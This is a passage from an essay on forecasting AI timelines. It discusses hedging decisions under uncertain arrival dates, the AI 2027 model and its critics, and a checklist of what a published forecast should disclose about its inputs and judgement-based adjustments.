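The hedge is the robust choice because its expected value never falls below 6.4. But if the chance of early arrival were between 0 and 5%, betting on late arrival would have an expected value of at least 9.5, compared with at most 7 for the hedge. The method therefore requires a range for the probability, though not an exact value.

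This supports the AI Futures Project's reply, because even a flawed model can help a planner set the range. The hedge in the table is worth at least 6.4 whether the planner uses the AI 2027 model's original 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 or the corrected 30%. titotal's criticism is stronger against people who treat a model's median as a deadline, or who make an irreversible choice that works out only if the median is right.

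Sometimes there is no good hedge. Someone in AI policy who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence the present government, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing half of each could work badly whether AGI comes early or late. If the hedge in the table were worth only 3 or 4, its worst expected value would be 3.4, lower than that of either bet. The planner would then have to choose which dates not to prepare for, and small differences in the forecast would matter again.

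### What a published forecast should state

A forecast also depends on choices made outside the model. Lifland and Jurkovic reported the AI 2027 model's output separately from their final forecast, so readers could see how much of the forecast came from judgement. In August 2026 Kokotajlo moved the model's date for the automated coder one month earlier, because real progress had been about 75% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

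Judgement can also influence the inputs. The August update discloses that Lifland saw the results of a simplified model before he chose some of his parameters for the full one. A forecaster who has seen the date can unintentionally adjust the inputs towards a preferred answer.

A published forecast should define its milestone and give the date on which the forecaster made it. It should also state:

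- which inputs have the same value in every run, and how far the date moves when those values change
- the distribution of every other input, where it came from, and whether the forecaster had already seen the resulting date when choosing it
- which inputs vary together, how strongly, and which ones the model treats as independent
- the weight on each shape of growth, and the date that each shape gives by itself
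- the share of runs that never reach the milestone or are unfinished when the simulation ends, and whether the percentiles include them
- every condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, with a clear test of whether it held
- the model's own result alongside the final forecast, with the size of each adjustment and the reason for it
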